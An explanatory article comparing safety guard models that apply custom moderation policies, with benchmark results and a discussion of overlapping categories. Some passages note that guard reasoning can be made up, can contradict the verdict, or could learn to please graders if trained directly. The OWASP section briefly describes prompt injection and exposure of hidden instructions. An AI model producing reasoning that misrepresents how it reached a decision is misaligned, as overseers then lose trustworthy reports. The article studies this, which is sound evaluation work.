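They also tested whether it helps to explain before giving a verdict. After ordinary supervised training, explaining first lowered F1 on all eight groups of safety tests, by an average of 1.4 points. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and categories. After that, explaining first did better in six of the eight groups, although the average gain was only 0.5 points. These tests used the default categories, so the effect on custom policies could differ. The result suggests that reasoning is more useful when training rewards the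 verdicts it leads to, as OpenAI's training of Safety Reasoner did.

The released YuFeng-XGuard skips the reinforcement learning and gives the category as the first token of its answer, to save time. The explanation is optional.

### Whether the reasoning explains the verdict

An operator may read a guard's reasoning hoping to learn whether the policy decided the verdict. YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict before writing its explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict.

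In one example published by Lin and colleagues, a rule prohibits sensual descriptions that use more than three adjectives for a body part. The text has three adjectives for a woman's fingers and two for her collarbone. YuFeng-XGuard flagged it with a confidence of 0.90. Its explanation gives the number of adjectives as four, but lists five and applies them all to the collarbone. The verdict might be defensible if the rule covers all the adjectives together, but the explanation is based on a misreading of the text.

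In another example, an online shop bans a long list of goods, including hunting tools. YuFeng-XGuard correctly flagged a request to advertise a weasel trap, but its explanation refers to wildlife protection laws and local licensing, which the policy doesn't mention. An operator couldn't tell from that explanation whether the guard had applied the ban on hunting tools or relied on what it already associated with trapping animals.

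gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it gives its label, so its reasoning can affect the verdict. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly. It wants to preserve the reasoning's value for monitoring, and a model trained to produce acceptable reasoning might learn to write what the graders like.

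The reasoning can also contradict the verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) check separately whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. After ordinary training on written reasoning, their guard sometimes described a text as harmful and then allowed it, or described it as harmless and then blocked it. Removing inconsistent examples from the training data made both errors less common. They tested the guard on ordinary safety benchmarks, so the results don't show how often this happens with custom policies.

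Reasoning that passes both checks could still be a justification for a verdict the model reached in some other way. The training data may encourage this. For ConsisGuard, LPG and Nvidia's guards, a larger model wrote the example reasoning after it had received the correct verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) points out that teams who build reasoning guards generally don't test whether the explanations reflect how the model reached its verdict.

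Changing the policy and seeing whether the verdict changes is a better test of whether a model follows the policy than reading its reasoning. In the rule-removal test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so written reasoning seems to make verdicts depend more on the rules. Citing a rule is weaker evidence, since LPG usually cited the right rule even when it failed to apply it.

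OpenAI reports no test of whether gpt-oss-safeguard stops enforcing a rule once it is removed from the policy, but an operator could run a small one by deleting a rule and submitting texts that break only that rule. If the model still flagged them, its reasoning might help the operator find the cause, for example by citing the deleted rule.

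## CoPE and Shieldstral: small guards trained on many policies

Written reasoning adds computation to every verdict, which matters to a site that screens every post. CoPE and Shieldstral skip it and answer with a single token. Their developers instead tried to teach the models to follow policies through the training data, which pairs the same or nearly the same text with policies that call for different labels.

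### One text, two labels

Suppose the recipe site's guard trains on two texts and two policies. Policy A forbids alcohol as an ingredient but allows it as a drink with the meal, and Policy B does the reverse.

| Text | Policy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Simmer the chicken in red wine." | A | violation |
| "Simmer the chicken in red wine." | B | safe |
| "Serve the chicken with a glass of red wine." | A | safe |
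| "Serve the chicken with a glass of red wine." | B | violation |

A model that ignores either the text or the policy gets exactly two of the four rows right. Sadhu and colleagues used this arrangement to test guards, and here it serves as training data.

A model learns less from policies that differ only in strictness. Suppose policy C forbids any mention of alcohol and policy D forbids only encouraging people to get drunk. The chicken in wine violates C but not D, and "Drink until you can't stand" violates both. A model could get all four labels right from a rough sense of how bad the text is and how strict the policy sounds, without applying any particular clause.

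### CoPE's policies and labels

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) calls its method "contradictory example training". The CoPE model is a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for Google's Gemma 2 9B. It reads a policy and a text and outputs 1 or 0.

Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which has a commercial interest in the results. Its labelling service runs on CoPE, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale*. Zentropi released CoPE's weights openly, but requires a commercial licence for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the version of CoPE's successor that also handles images and video.

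The training policies cover hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. Each policy has a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples.

The method depends on clear policies. If a policy forbids "offensive content about protected groups", a model can get most labels right from its usual idea of offensiveness and never needs the text of the rule. The team therefore left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. They refined the remaining rules with a procedure they call "binocular labeling":

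1. The team drafted a policy, and the language model Claude 3 Opus reworded it while keeping its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both wordings.
3. People reviewed only the texts that got different labels, and kept whichever label was more faithful to the original draft.
4. The team clarified the draft and started again, until the labels under the two wordings agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

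This saves much human labelling, but it can't catch every error. If GPT-4's prior led SafetyKit to give a text the same wrong label under both wordings, the labels matched and nobody reviewed the text. CoPE's training data may therefore reflect some of GPT-4's prior. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers would apply in the same way, but an F1 above 0.9 in step 4 only shows that one tool labelled consistently across two wordings.

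The team began with a moderately strict policy in each area and wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five smaller variants of each of the five policies by deleting a definition or subcategory, such as one protected group from a hate speech policy. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies in each of those areas, each with its own labels for the same texts.

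The small deletions are probably the most valuable part. Deleting a group from the policy makes an insult aimed at that group "safe", while an equally nasty insult aimed at a group still on the list remains a violation. The model can't get both labels right by being stricter or more lenient overall, so it has to use the list of groups. The published training recipes for DynaGuard and LPG don't describe any examples of this kind.

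### CoPE's results

Few public benchmarks suit a guard like CoPE, because most don't disclose the instructions their labellers followed, and some instructions are as vague as "label hate speech". Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore built their own test from texts and policy variants randomly held back from training. They also used Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. The table shows F1 in percent, with a dash where the team left out a guard because its taxonomy doesn't cover the area.

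| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o in every row. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this doesn't show how CoPE compares with current frontier models. The results also leave out violent threats and drug sales, although the team says it evaluated all seven areas.

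The policies define toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-4o caught 89% of the violations, but only 64% of its flags were correct. Llama 3.1 8B's precision was 33%. One would expect both results from models that apply a broader, everyday idea of toxicity. CoPE's precision was 93%.

GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction on harassment. All of its flags were correct, but it caught only 17% of the violations, while CoPE caught 78% with a precision of 69%. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether CoPE's relatively low score reflects inconsistent data or a harder category.

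CoPE performs better than the larger model on these policies, but it was trained on similar ones. A held-out policy may differ from a training policy by a single protected group. The training definitions conflict, so CoPE can't have succeeded by memorizing one definition per area. It could still have learned the range of definitions that Zentropi's writers use in each of the seven areas. That might not help it apply a policy outside those areas, such as an operator's rule on cooking wine.

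The two guards with fixed taxonomies scored within two points of CoPE on Ethos, so Ethos's definition of hate speech must be close to the usual one, and a model can do well there without reading the policy. The result is therefore weak evidence for strong generalization to policies unlike those in training, which Chakrabarti and colleagues cite it to support.

The CoPE team didn't test Gemma 2 9B without the adapter, or an adapter trained on the same texts under one policy per area, so we can't tell how much the contradictory labels contributed. They also report one score per area, averaged over policies. A paired score like PolicyShiftBench's would show how often CoPE classifies the same text correctly under two conflicting policies.

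### Shieldstral's questions

The French company Mistral took a different approach with Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard for text and images. In *Shieldstral*, published in July, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) turn every moderation task into a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a question, and the content to judge. For the recipe site, the question could be "Does this text mention an alcoholic drink, even as an ingredient?"

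Shieldstral's score comes from the values *z* that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

*s* = e^(*z*_yes) / (e^(*z*_yes) + e^(*z*_no))

If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 1, *s* is 0.73, which is above the default threshold of 0.5 and counts as a violation. A site with ten rules has to ask ten questions about each post. CoPE can check a whole policy at once, but its single-digit output doesn't show which rule the text broke.

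The training data has about 54.1 million examples. Public text datasets supplied 45.2 million, images supplied 4.5 million, and a language model generated 4.4 million. The team paired each harmful text in the public data with a question about the category it violates, answered "yes", and with questions about categories it doesn't violate, answered "no".

To generate the extra examples, the team gave a language model a safe text and two similar categories. The model rewrote the text so that it violated one category but not the other, and wrote a question about each. For instance, it might turn a description of a museum visit into a plan to steal a painting:

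| Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to steal a painting | Does this text encourage theft? | yes |
| Plan to steal a painting | Does this text encourage vandalism? | no |

As in CoPE's data, the text alone doesn't determine the answer, but here both answers follow from the ordinary meanings of "theft" and "vandalism". CoPE's training varies the boundary of a given category, while Shieldstral's mostly switches between familiar categories. Shieldstral's training teaches the model to answer the question in the prompt, which a guard needs to do, but gives it little practice with definitions that differ from what it would assume by default.

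Mistral's data cleaning may have reduced that practice further. The team had another language model check the labels in the public datasets and removed examples where it disagreed. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove labels that are correct only under a dataset's unusual definition.

Strictness has a similar problem. The team wrote strict instructions for datasets of attempts to trick a model and lenient ones for datasets about the quality of replies. Each dataset kept its own level, and the paper describes no examples where a stricter instruction changes the label of the same text. An operator who writes "be lenient" should check whether this changes the scores.

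### Benchmark scores

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's much larger reasoning guard, both average an F1 of 84.9% on the text benchmarks. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the averages for the other guards. These benchmarks mostly cover familiar harms, so Mistral also built an adaptability test with 52 narrow categories and the broader classes that contain them. The last three columns show F1 for three of the test's twelve broad classes.

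| Guard | Parameters | Text benchmarks | Physical harm | Hate and harassment | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3B | 84.9 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 84.9 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 84.0 | 62.6 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4B | 83.3 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 69.1 | 55.1 | 74.2 | 49.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 54.7 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 93.8 |

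On the full adaptability test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, Nemotron-3.5-Safety 91.8% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The first two models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Shieldstral came within three points of both using one token per question. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that the model needs a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

The text average hides a weakness in some languages. On prompts in Indonesian, Shieldstral's F1 is 55.5%, compared with 78.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

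The results for ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard show that scores on the text benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a guard answers a specific question. ShieldGemma came last on those benchmarks but tied Shieldstral on property crime. Qwen3Guard was nearly level with the leaders on text but fell far behind in all three classes. The negative examples in the adaptability test are also harmful but violate a different category, so a guard that flags anything harmful will get them wrong.

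### How new the test categories were

Mistral presents the adaptability test as evidence that Shieldstral generalizes to new policies. The team designed the test taxonomy separately from the training taxonomy and wrote one fixed question per category. Mistral reports that none of the 52 narrow test categories exactly matches any of the 73 in training, though 10 of the 12 broader classes have rough counterparts.

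The other broad classes aren't really new either. In the paper's comparison of the taxonomies, the training class for criminal activity covers property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes, which are three separate classes in the test. With these three, all twelve test classes overlap with the training classes.

Many of the narrow categories are also close:

| Training categories | Test categories |
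|---|---|
| Guns and illegal weapons; indiscriminate weapons | Conventional weapons; WMDs |
| Privacy violation; personal information | PII disclosure; doxxing; trade secrets; identity theft |
| Suicide and self-harm; need for suicide support | Suicide promotion; health risks |

PII is personally identifiable information, and doxxing is publishing someone's private details to expose them. A model trained on "indiscriminate weapons" has little new to learn about "WMDs". Trade secrets differ more from the training category beside them, although the training taxonomy also has a class for intellectual property.

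The test shows that Shieldstral can handle new category names and different groupings, which is useful to an operator who wants to divide ordinary harms in their own way. It doesn't show how the model handles bans on harmless things, such as cooking wine or mentioning a rival bank, because none of the test categories resembles these and the questions use words in their usual senses.

Language models wrote both Shieldstral's training data and the test set by rewriting safe texts, and this similarity might also have helped Shieldstral. But different language models wrote each set, and gpt-oss-safeguard did better on the test set without Shieldstral's training.

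In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak calls it an open question how faithfully any such guard follows a supplied policy rather than its priors. ROOST, the open-source safety organization that worked with OpenAI on the gpt-oss-safeguard guide, found in its tests that Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with terse ones, but Ponak gives no figures. If the finding holds, Mistral's results with one-line questions may understate how well Shieldstral can do with a fuller policy, at least for familiar harms.

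### What the generated examples changed

Calvi and colleagues measured what each training stage added, using a separate validation set built like the adaptability test. The base model answered "no" to every question and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer must be "yes" for the other 62.2%. A guard that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 76.7% on this set.

The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall. They measure how often the guard answered "yes" about a text that violated only a different category.

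| Training | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 46.0% | about 8% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 95.0% | about 50% | 84.4% |
| Final model, merged from three | 85.7% | about 12% | 88.7% |

The paper credits the generated examples with a gain from 61.1% to 84.4%. Most of that gain came from the model answering "yes" more often. The examples were meant to teach the model to tell similar categories apart, but the gap between recall and the false positive rate grew only from about 38 to 45 percentage points.

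The big improvement came from blending the weights of three models: 60% from the model trained on all the data, 30% from the model trained only on public data, and 10% from Mistral's general instruction-following model. The final version's gap is about 73 points. Merging can't add knowledge that none of the three models had, so the generated examples may have taught more than the middle row suggests. A threshold of 0.5 that suited neither of the separately trained guards could have hidden some of that learning.

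This makes it hard to attribute Shieldstral's adaptability to contrasting examples alone. PolicyShiftGuard's training on images offers a cleaner comparison. Song and colleagues trained on the same pairs with and without a penalty for ignoring the policy, and the penalty made a large difference.

### UniGuard: how far policy training carries over

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether training on one set of policies helps with another. UniGuard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. Its main training contains no custom policies. The team presented each of 1,000 ordinary safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a long conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. They trained the model to represent the same case similarly in every format.

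The team then added training data with written policies, based on the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's actions violate a given policy. They used DynaBench, which contains business rules for chatbots, to test on policies from other sources. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 4.26 | 56.67 |
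| UniGuard | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| UniGuard with added policies | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.79 | 76.90 |

The added policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score by 5.5 points but the DynaBench score by only 0.4. Pham and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the added policies coming from the same domain as PolicyGuardBench. Training on those policies evidently helped little with other kinds of rules.

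DynaBench may not have left much room to improve, since even GPT-5.2 scored only two points higher than UniGuard. The experiment also added policies but, as far as the paper describes, didn't pair the same case with policies that disagree about it. The result is therefore evidence that adding policy text alone doesn't help much, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of contrasting policies.

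Before custom policies were added to its training data, UniGuard had already gained 18 points on DynaBench and come within a point of DynaGuard-4B, which scored 75.50 in the same tests. DynaGuard's developers had found that ordinary safety training barely helped on DynaBench, but their safety data consisted mostly of short exchanges. Training on long conversations seems to account for part of what looked like an ability to apply rules.

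### Choosing a guard

On 6 October 2026, ROOST and the company Musubi published a guide to selecting open safety models. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) lists the guide's four questions for operators: how accurate a model is on their policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes.

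Musubi has an interest in the answers, because the guide marks the launch of its own guard, PolicyLM-1.7B. PolicyLM reads a policy and scores each of several categories between 0 and 1 in a single pass. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat, whereas guards that write out an answer can take seconds per check. A guide that considers cost and speed as well as accuracy favours small models of this type. The questions are still sensible, and an operator can answer them without relying on Musubi's figures.

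The recipe site should test accuracy and steerability separately, because a guard can score well on past posts just because its default judgments already match the site's policy. To measure steerability, the site can exempt cooking wine from the alcohol rule and check that the right verdicts change and the others don't. ROOST and Musubi plan a workshop on 27 October where participants can run their own policies through several guards and compare the results.

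The guide also covers routing, or deciding which model handles which text. A site might run a small guard on every post and send uncertain cases, say those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, to a larger model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If the small guard relies on its prior and scores the chicken in wine recipe at 0.03, the larger guard never receives it. Casanova and colleagues found that models can be just as confident when they judge by the wrong definition, so the site should also send the larger guard, or a human editor, a random sample of the posts that the small guard confidently passed.

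## Ambiguous and overlapping categories: SafePyramid and other evidence

Even a guard that applies its policy perfectly can give an arbitrary answer if the policy doesn't settle the case. Suppose a member of the recipe site posts instructions for kombucha, a fermented tea that contains a little alcohol. The site's rule covers any reference to an alcoholic drink but doesn't specify how strong a drink must be to count, so two careful readers could reach opposite verdicts.

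A comment that advertises half-price whisky breaks both the alcohol rule and the advertising rule, so "violation" is the correct verdict whichever rule the guard applies. But if the guard can name only one category, its choice between the two is arbitrary.

Now suppose the site adds a catch-all category, "other breaches of the house rules". The whisky comment fits there too, because advertising whisky breaches the house rules. A guard could therefore choose the catch-all instead of a specific category, and the operator would learn very little from that choice.

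| Fault | Example | Effect on "safe" or "violation" | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition leaves a case undecided | Kombucha | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Two categories cover the same case | Whisky advert | Usually none | Arbitrary, if the guard can name only one |
| A catch-all competes with specific categories | Whisky advert filed under "other" | Usually none | Correct but uninformative |

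If a site treats categories differently, the category can decide whether a comment stays up. For example, the site might flag alcohol at a score of 0.5 and advertising at 0.8. A vague catch-all such as "other inappropriate content" can also lead to wrong verdicts, because it leaves many cases undecided.

### SafePyramid's three levels

SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne released in June 2026, tests how well models apply policies whose rules affect one another. It has 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty.

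In one conversation, the founder of a smart-home company asks a chatbot how to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The easiest policy for this conversation has 17 rules, and the chatbot breaks six of them. Another rule forbids instructions for scraping voice recordings from websites. The chatbot never gives such instructions, but a guard that matches rules by topic will wrongly flag this rule as broken because it also concerns voice recordings.

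| Level | What it adds | Average rules per policy | Average broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Rules that a guard can judge one at a time | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| L1 | Exceptions that waive a rule, and conditions that make a rule stricter | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 | A fictional framework with invented terms for the same kinds of rules | 33.0 | 6.8 |

L2 is the closest to a policy with unfamiliar categories. Its terms have no meaning outside the prompt, so a model can't rely on its ordinary notion of harm.

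The guard must list every broken rule and no others. A binary verdict would be a poor test of the guard, since the average conversation breaks more than five rules and a guard that always answered "violation" would nearly always be right. The full list also lets an operator check which rules led to a decision.

### The models' scores

Zhang and colleagues gave the complete policy to ten general models, each at its strongest reasoning setting, and to both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right. The scores exclude conversations the model refused to judge.

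| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% | 0.4% |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
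| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The paper calls GPT-5.5 the best model, based on a lenient measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct lists of broken rules. If a conversation breaks six rules, a list with one omission, one false entry or one of each gets half credit, and anything worse gets none. GPT-5.5 averages 54.2% on this measure, and Claude Opus 4.7 averages 52.9%. When only exact lists count, Claude scores higher than GPT-5.5 at L0 and L2.

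L1 policies have nearly twice as many rules to get right as L0 policies, so the fall from L0 to L1 isn't clear evidence that exceptions and conditions confuse the models. The paper's overall error figures imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of the rules at both levels. At that rate, a longer list alone would produce roughly the drop from 54% to 35%. At L2 the model does get worse at judging individual rules, with an error rate between 6% and 9%.

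The same explanation doesn't work for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which misjudged 6% to 8% of the rules at L0 and at least 11% at L1. The model seems to have had trouble reading a long policy with exceptions, even though OpenAI trained it to reason from written policies.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' mistakes. At L0, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. At L1, most models made more errors on exceptions than on any other type of rule, often because they applied an exception after seeing a single phrase that seemed to trigger it. In one L2 case, GPT-5.5 reported conditions as broken rules instead of using them to judge other rules. It had handled the same condition correctly at L1, before the rewrite into fictional terms.

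More reasoning helped most where the rules were hardest. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the maximum made little difference at L0, but improved its partial-credit score by 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 points at L2.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Language models wrote SafePyramid's conversations and policies, and three of them voted on whether each rule was broken. Human experts then reviewed a random sample and removed any case whose label they disputed or whose wording they found ambiguous. The benchmark therefore aims at cases where the policy gives an answer, so most of the errors should come from the models rather than the policies.

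Some disputed labels probably remain, because the experts reviewed only a sample and agreed with the models' labels "over 90%" of the time. At L2, an exact match requires all 33 of a policy's labels to agree, so if 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match the full list only about half the time. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so it's unclear how well a trained moderator would do with 33 rules written in invented terms.

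### AdaGuard: flagging a violation and naming it

The September 2026 paper *AdaGuard* scores both the verdict and the list of broken rules, so it shows how much a binary score can miss. Its guards judge records of AI agents' actions, such as sending a document on a user's behalf, against policies of 1 to 100 rules.

On AdaptiveSafety, the paper's own test set of 1,000 examples, AdaGuard-8B gave the right binary verdict for 89.5% of them and named the exact set of broken rules for 77.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 76.1% and 52.7%. But half the examples break no rule, and a verdict of "safe" counts as an exact list for those. The second column below is calculated from the published scores and covers only the 500 examples that break at least one rule.

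| Model | Violations flagged | Violations with the exact list | Listed rules that were really broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2% | 57% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8% | 47% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.4% | 43% | 64.8% |
| Jev | 88.2% | 39% | 39.7% |

GPT-5.2 caught the most violations of the four, but more than half of the rules it cited weren't broken. A site that only hides offending posts could tolerate that better than one that tells members which rule they broke. (Gemini's scores are low partly because 103 of its answers didn't follow the required format, and the paper counts those as errors.)

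AdaGuard had an advantage on this test because it trained on 10,939 examples made the same way. Those examples included policies padded with relevant rules that the agent hadn't broken, which gave it good practice at leaving such rules out. Training also rewarded a complete and correct list of broken rules more than a partial one.

On DynaBench, where AdaGuard had no such advantage, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict in 83.1% of conversations and the exact list of broken rules in 82.9%, compared with 76.8% and 70.7% for AdaGuard-8B. The published recall figures are consistent with exactly one broken rule per violating conversation on DynaBench and about 1.4 on AdaptiveSafety. Naming the broken rule is evidently much easier for a strong general model when there is only one.

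Long policies didn't hurt AdaGuard much. With 51 to 100 rules, AdaGuard-8B gave the exact list of broken rules 77.2% of the time. Extra rules are probably easy to dismiss when they are unrelated to the case, but SafePyramid's unbroken rules are on the same topic as the conversation, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

### Self-harm and harm to others

Some pairs of categories cause many more errors than others. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (Fetouh, Labib et al., 2026) describes a system that sorts Arabic prompts into seven categories, including self-harm, harm to others, bullying and harassment. It classified 89.7% of 2,405 development prompts correctly. It labelled 28 prompts about harming others as self-harm and 27 prompts about self-harm as harm to others, which together make up about 22% of its errors. In another 26 errors, it confused bullying with harassment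 or the reverse.

The boundary between self-harm and harm to others is clear in principle, because it depends on who gets hurt, but prompts in both categories use the same words for weapons and injuries. The system extracts these words and adds them to the prompt as an extra clue, but they don't help it identify the target. Most of these mistakes therefore seem to come from the model. A few may instead come from the task, which allows only one label even though a prompt about killing someone and then oneself belongs to both categories.

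Both categories count as harmful, so a binary verdict would hide this confusion. But in a chat service, the category may determine whether a distressed user sees a crisis line number.

The system is a fine-tuned classifier that is not given category definitions. Its errors show which categories are easy to confuse, but a guard model might confuse them less often if its prompt included a sentence about who is harmed.

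### Overlaps written into a schema

The categories in the European Union's transparency database for content moderation themselves overlap. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report each moderation decision to the database under one of 17 broad categories. Fourteen name a type of harm and three are catch-alls. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) compared the categories with the terms and conditions of 31 large services.

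One of the catch-alls is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its official subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't allow. Other categories cover much of this, such as the ones for protecting minors and for unsafe or prohibited products. The catch-all also fits anything else that the platform's terms prohibit, even when another category describes it. A platform that removes an advert for a banned product can therefore truthfully choose either category, and the schema has no rule for deciding between them.

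In another pair, every case of "Cyber violence against women" also belongs in "Cyber violence".

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 assign categories to passages from the services' terms. The catch-all made up 21.4% of its 6,225 assignments, more than any other category, and often appeared alongside a specific one. This is consistent with the overlap in the schema but adds little independent evidence. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only 29.8% of GPT-4.1's assignments matched hers, and only 12% of its catch-all assignments did. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the taxonomy, the model or the single annotator caused the mismatch.

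A guard with these 17 categories in its prompt would have the same choice as the platforms. It could correctly report nearly everything as an "other violation", but the reports would then be useless.

### When people can't separate the categories either

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a list for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested that list against reports of real incidents. They had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of risk and then checked the results by hand.

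The share of correct labels ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases. It was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions. Attackers often expose these instructions to write a better injection, so many incidents involve both risks.

Three other categories overlap even more: misinformation, people using AI as a weapon, and attacks that get past safety filters through images, video or audio. A deepfake video that spreads political lies can fit all three. Lambros and Wilson conclude that neither models nor people can reliably tell these categories apart, and they attribute this to the categories themselves.

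The evidence about people is weaker than that conclusion suggests. One of the researchers reviewed all 1,200 incidents in the reference set alone, so the study can't measure whether two people would agree. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer labelled each incident and disagreed with the models' consensus on about 900 (75%). After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus on only 553. This means that in at least roughly 350 cases, a person who knew the taxonomy well switched from their initial answer to the models'. The reviewer may have found the categories unclear or may have deferred to the models. Overlap is also not the only source of disagreement, because about 38% of the incidents belonged in none of the categories.

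The deepfake example is convincing even without those figures. One category describes the video's content, another its maker's intent, and the third its medium. The definitions don't make these categories mutually exclusive, and all three fit the video, so a model that picks any one of them is correct.

### Model error or taxonomy fault

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith divide labelling errors into those that come from an incomplete definition and those that come from applying a complete definition wrongly. To test whether a definition is complete, they suggest giving it to two experts who can't consult each other. If the definition is complete, the two should agree almost perfectly.

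An operator can use this test on any pair of categories that a guard confuses. If two people agree and the guard disagrees with both, the guard made the error. If they disagree about kombucha, the definition needs revising, and replacing the guard won't help. Letting both people choose more than one category also helps. If each independently files the whisky advert under both alcohol and advertising, the definitions are clear and the mistake was to require a single label.

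But reviewers can agree even when a definition is poor. Two reviewers from the same country may both assume that kombucha is a soft drink, while a moderator elsewhere may not. Halterman and Keith therefore add a second standard, that a definition should address every point experts in the field consider relevant. They limit their argument to tasks where a complete definition gives every text one correct label, which may not be possible for a category like rudeness.

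### How zero-shot labelling hides an unfinished definition

Before language models, a team that wanted thousands of texts labelled had to instruct human annotators. Annotators labelling protests, for example, would ask whether strikes count, how many people have to be present and whether a violent crowd qualifies. Answering these questions forced the team to finish defining the category.

A zero-shot model will label every text as "protest" or "not protest" even when it is given no definition of the word. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure". The labels look plausible, so researchers who use the model may never notice that they haven't decided what counts as a protest. Halterman and Keith's examples include one of their own earlier papers, in which they asked a model whether police in India had failed to intervene in communal violence, without defining what counts as intervening.

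Established definitions of protest differ on these points. Of four well-known protest codebooks, one explicitly excludes labor strikes, one leaves them out for lack of resources, and two include them. A sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows describes a protest under some of the four codebooks but not others.

Halterman and Keith then simulated what happens when a definition has a gap. In their data, peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome, such as the vote against the government, and violent ones strongly lowered it. One version of the definition excluded violence, and the other didn't mention it. With the incomplete definition, the estimated effect of protests stayed wrong however accurate the model was, though greater accuracy made the estimate more precise. A standard statistical correction based on 1,000 human labels didn't fix the error, because the human labels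 had the same gap. Halterman and Keith built the simulation so that violence mattered, which means it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

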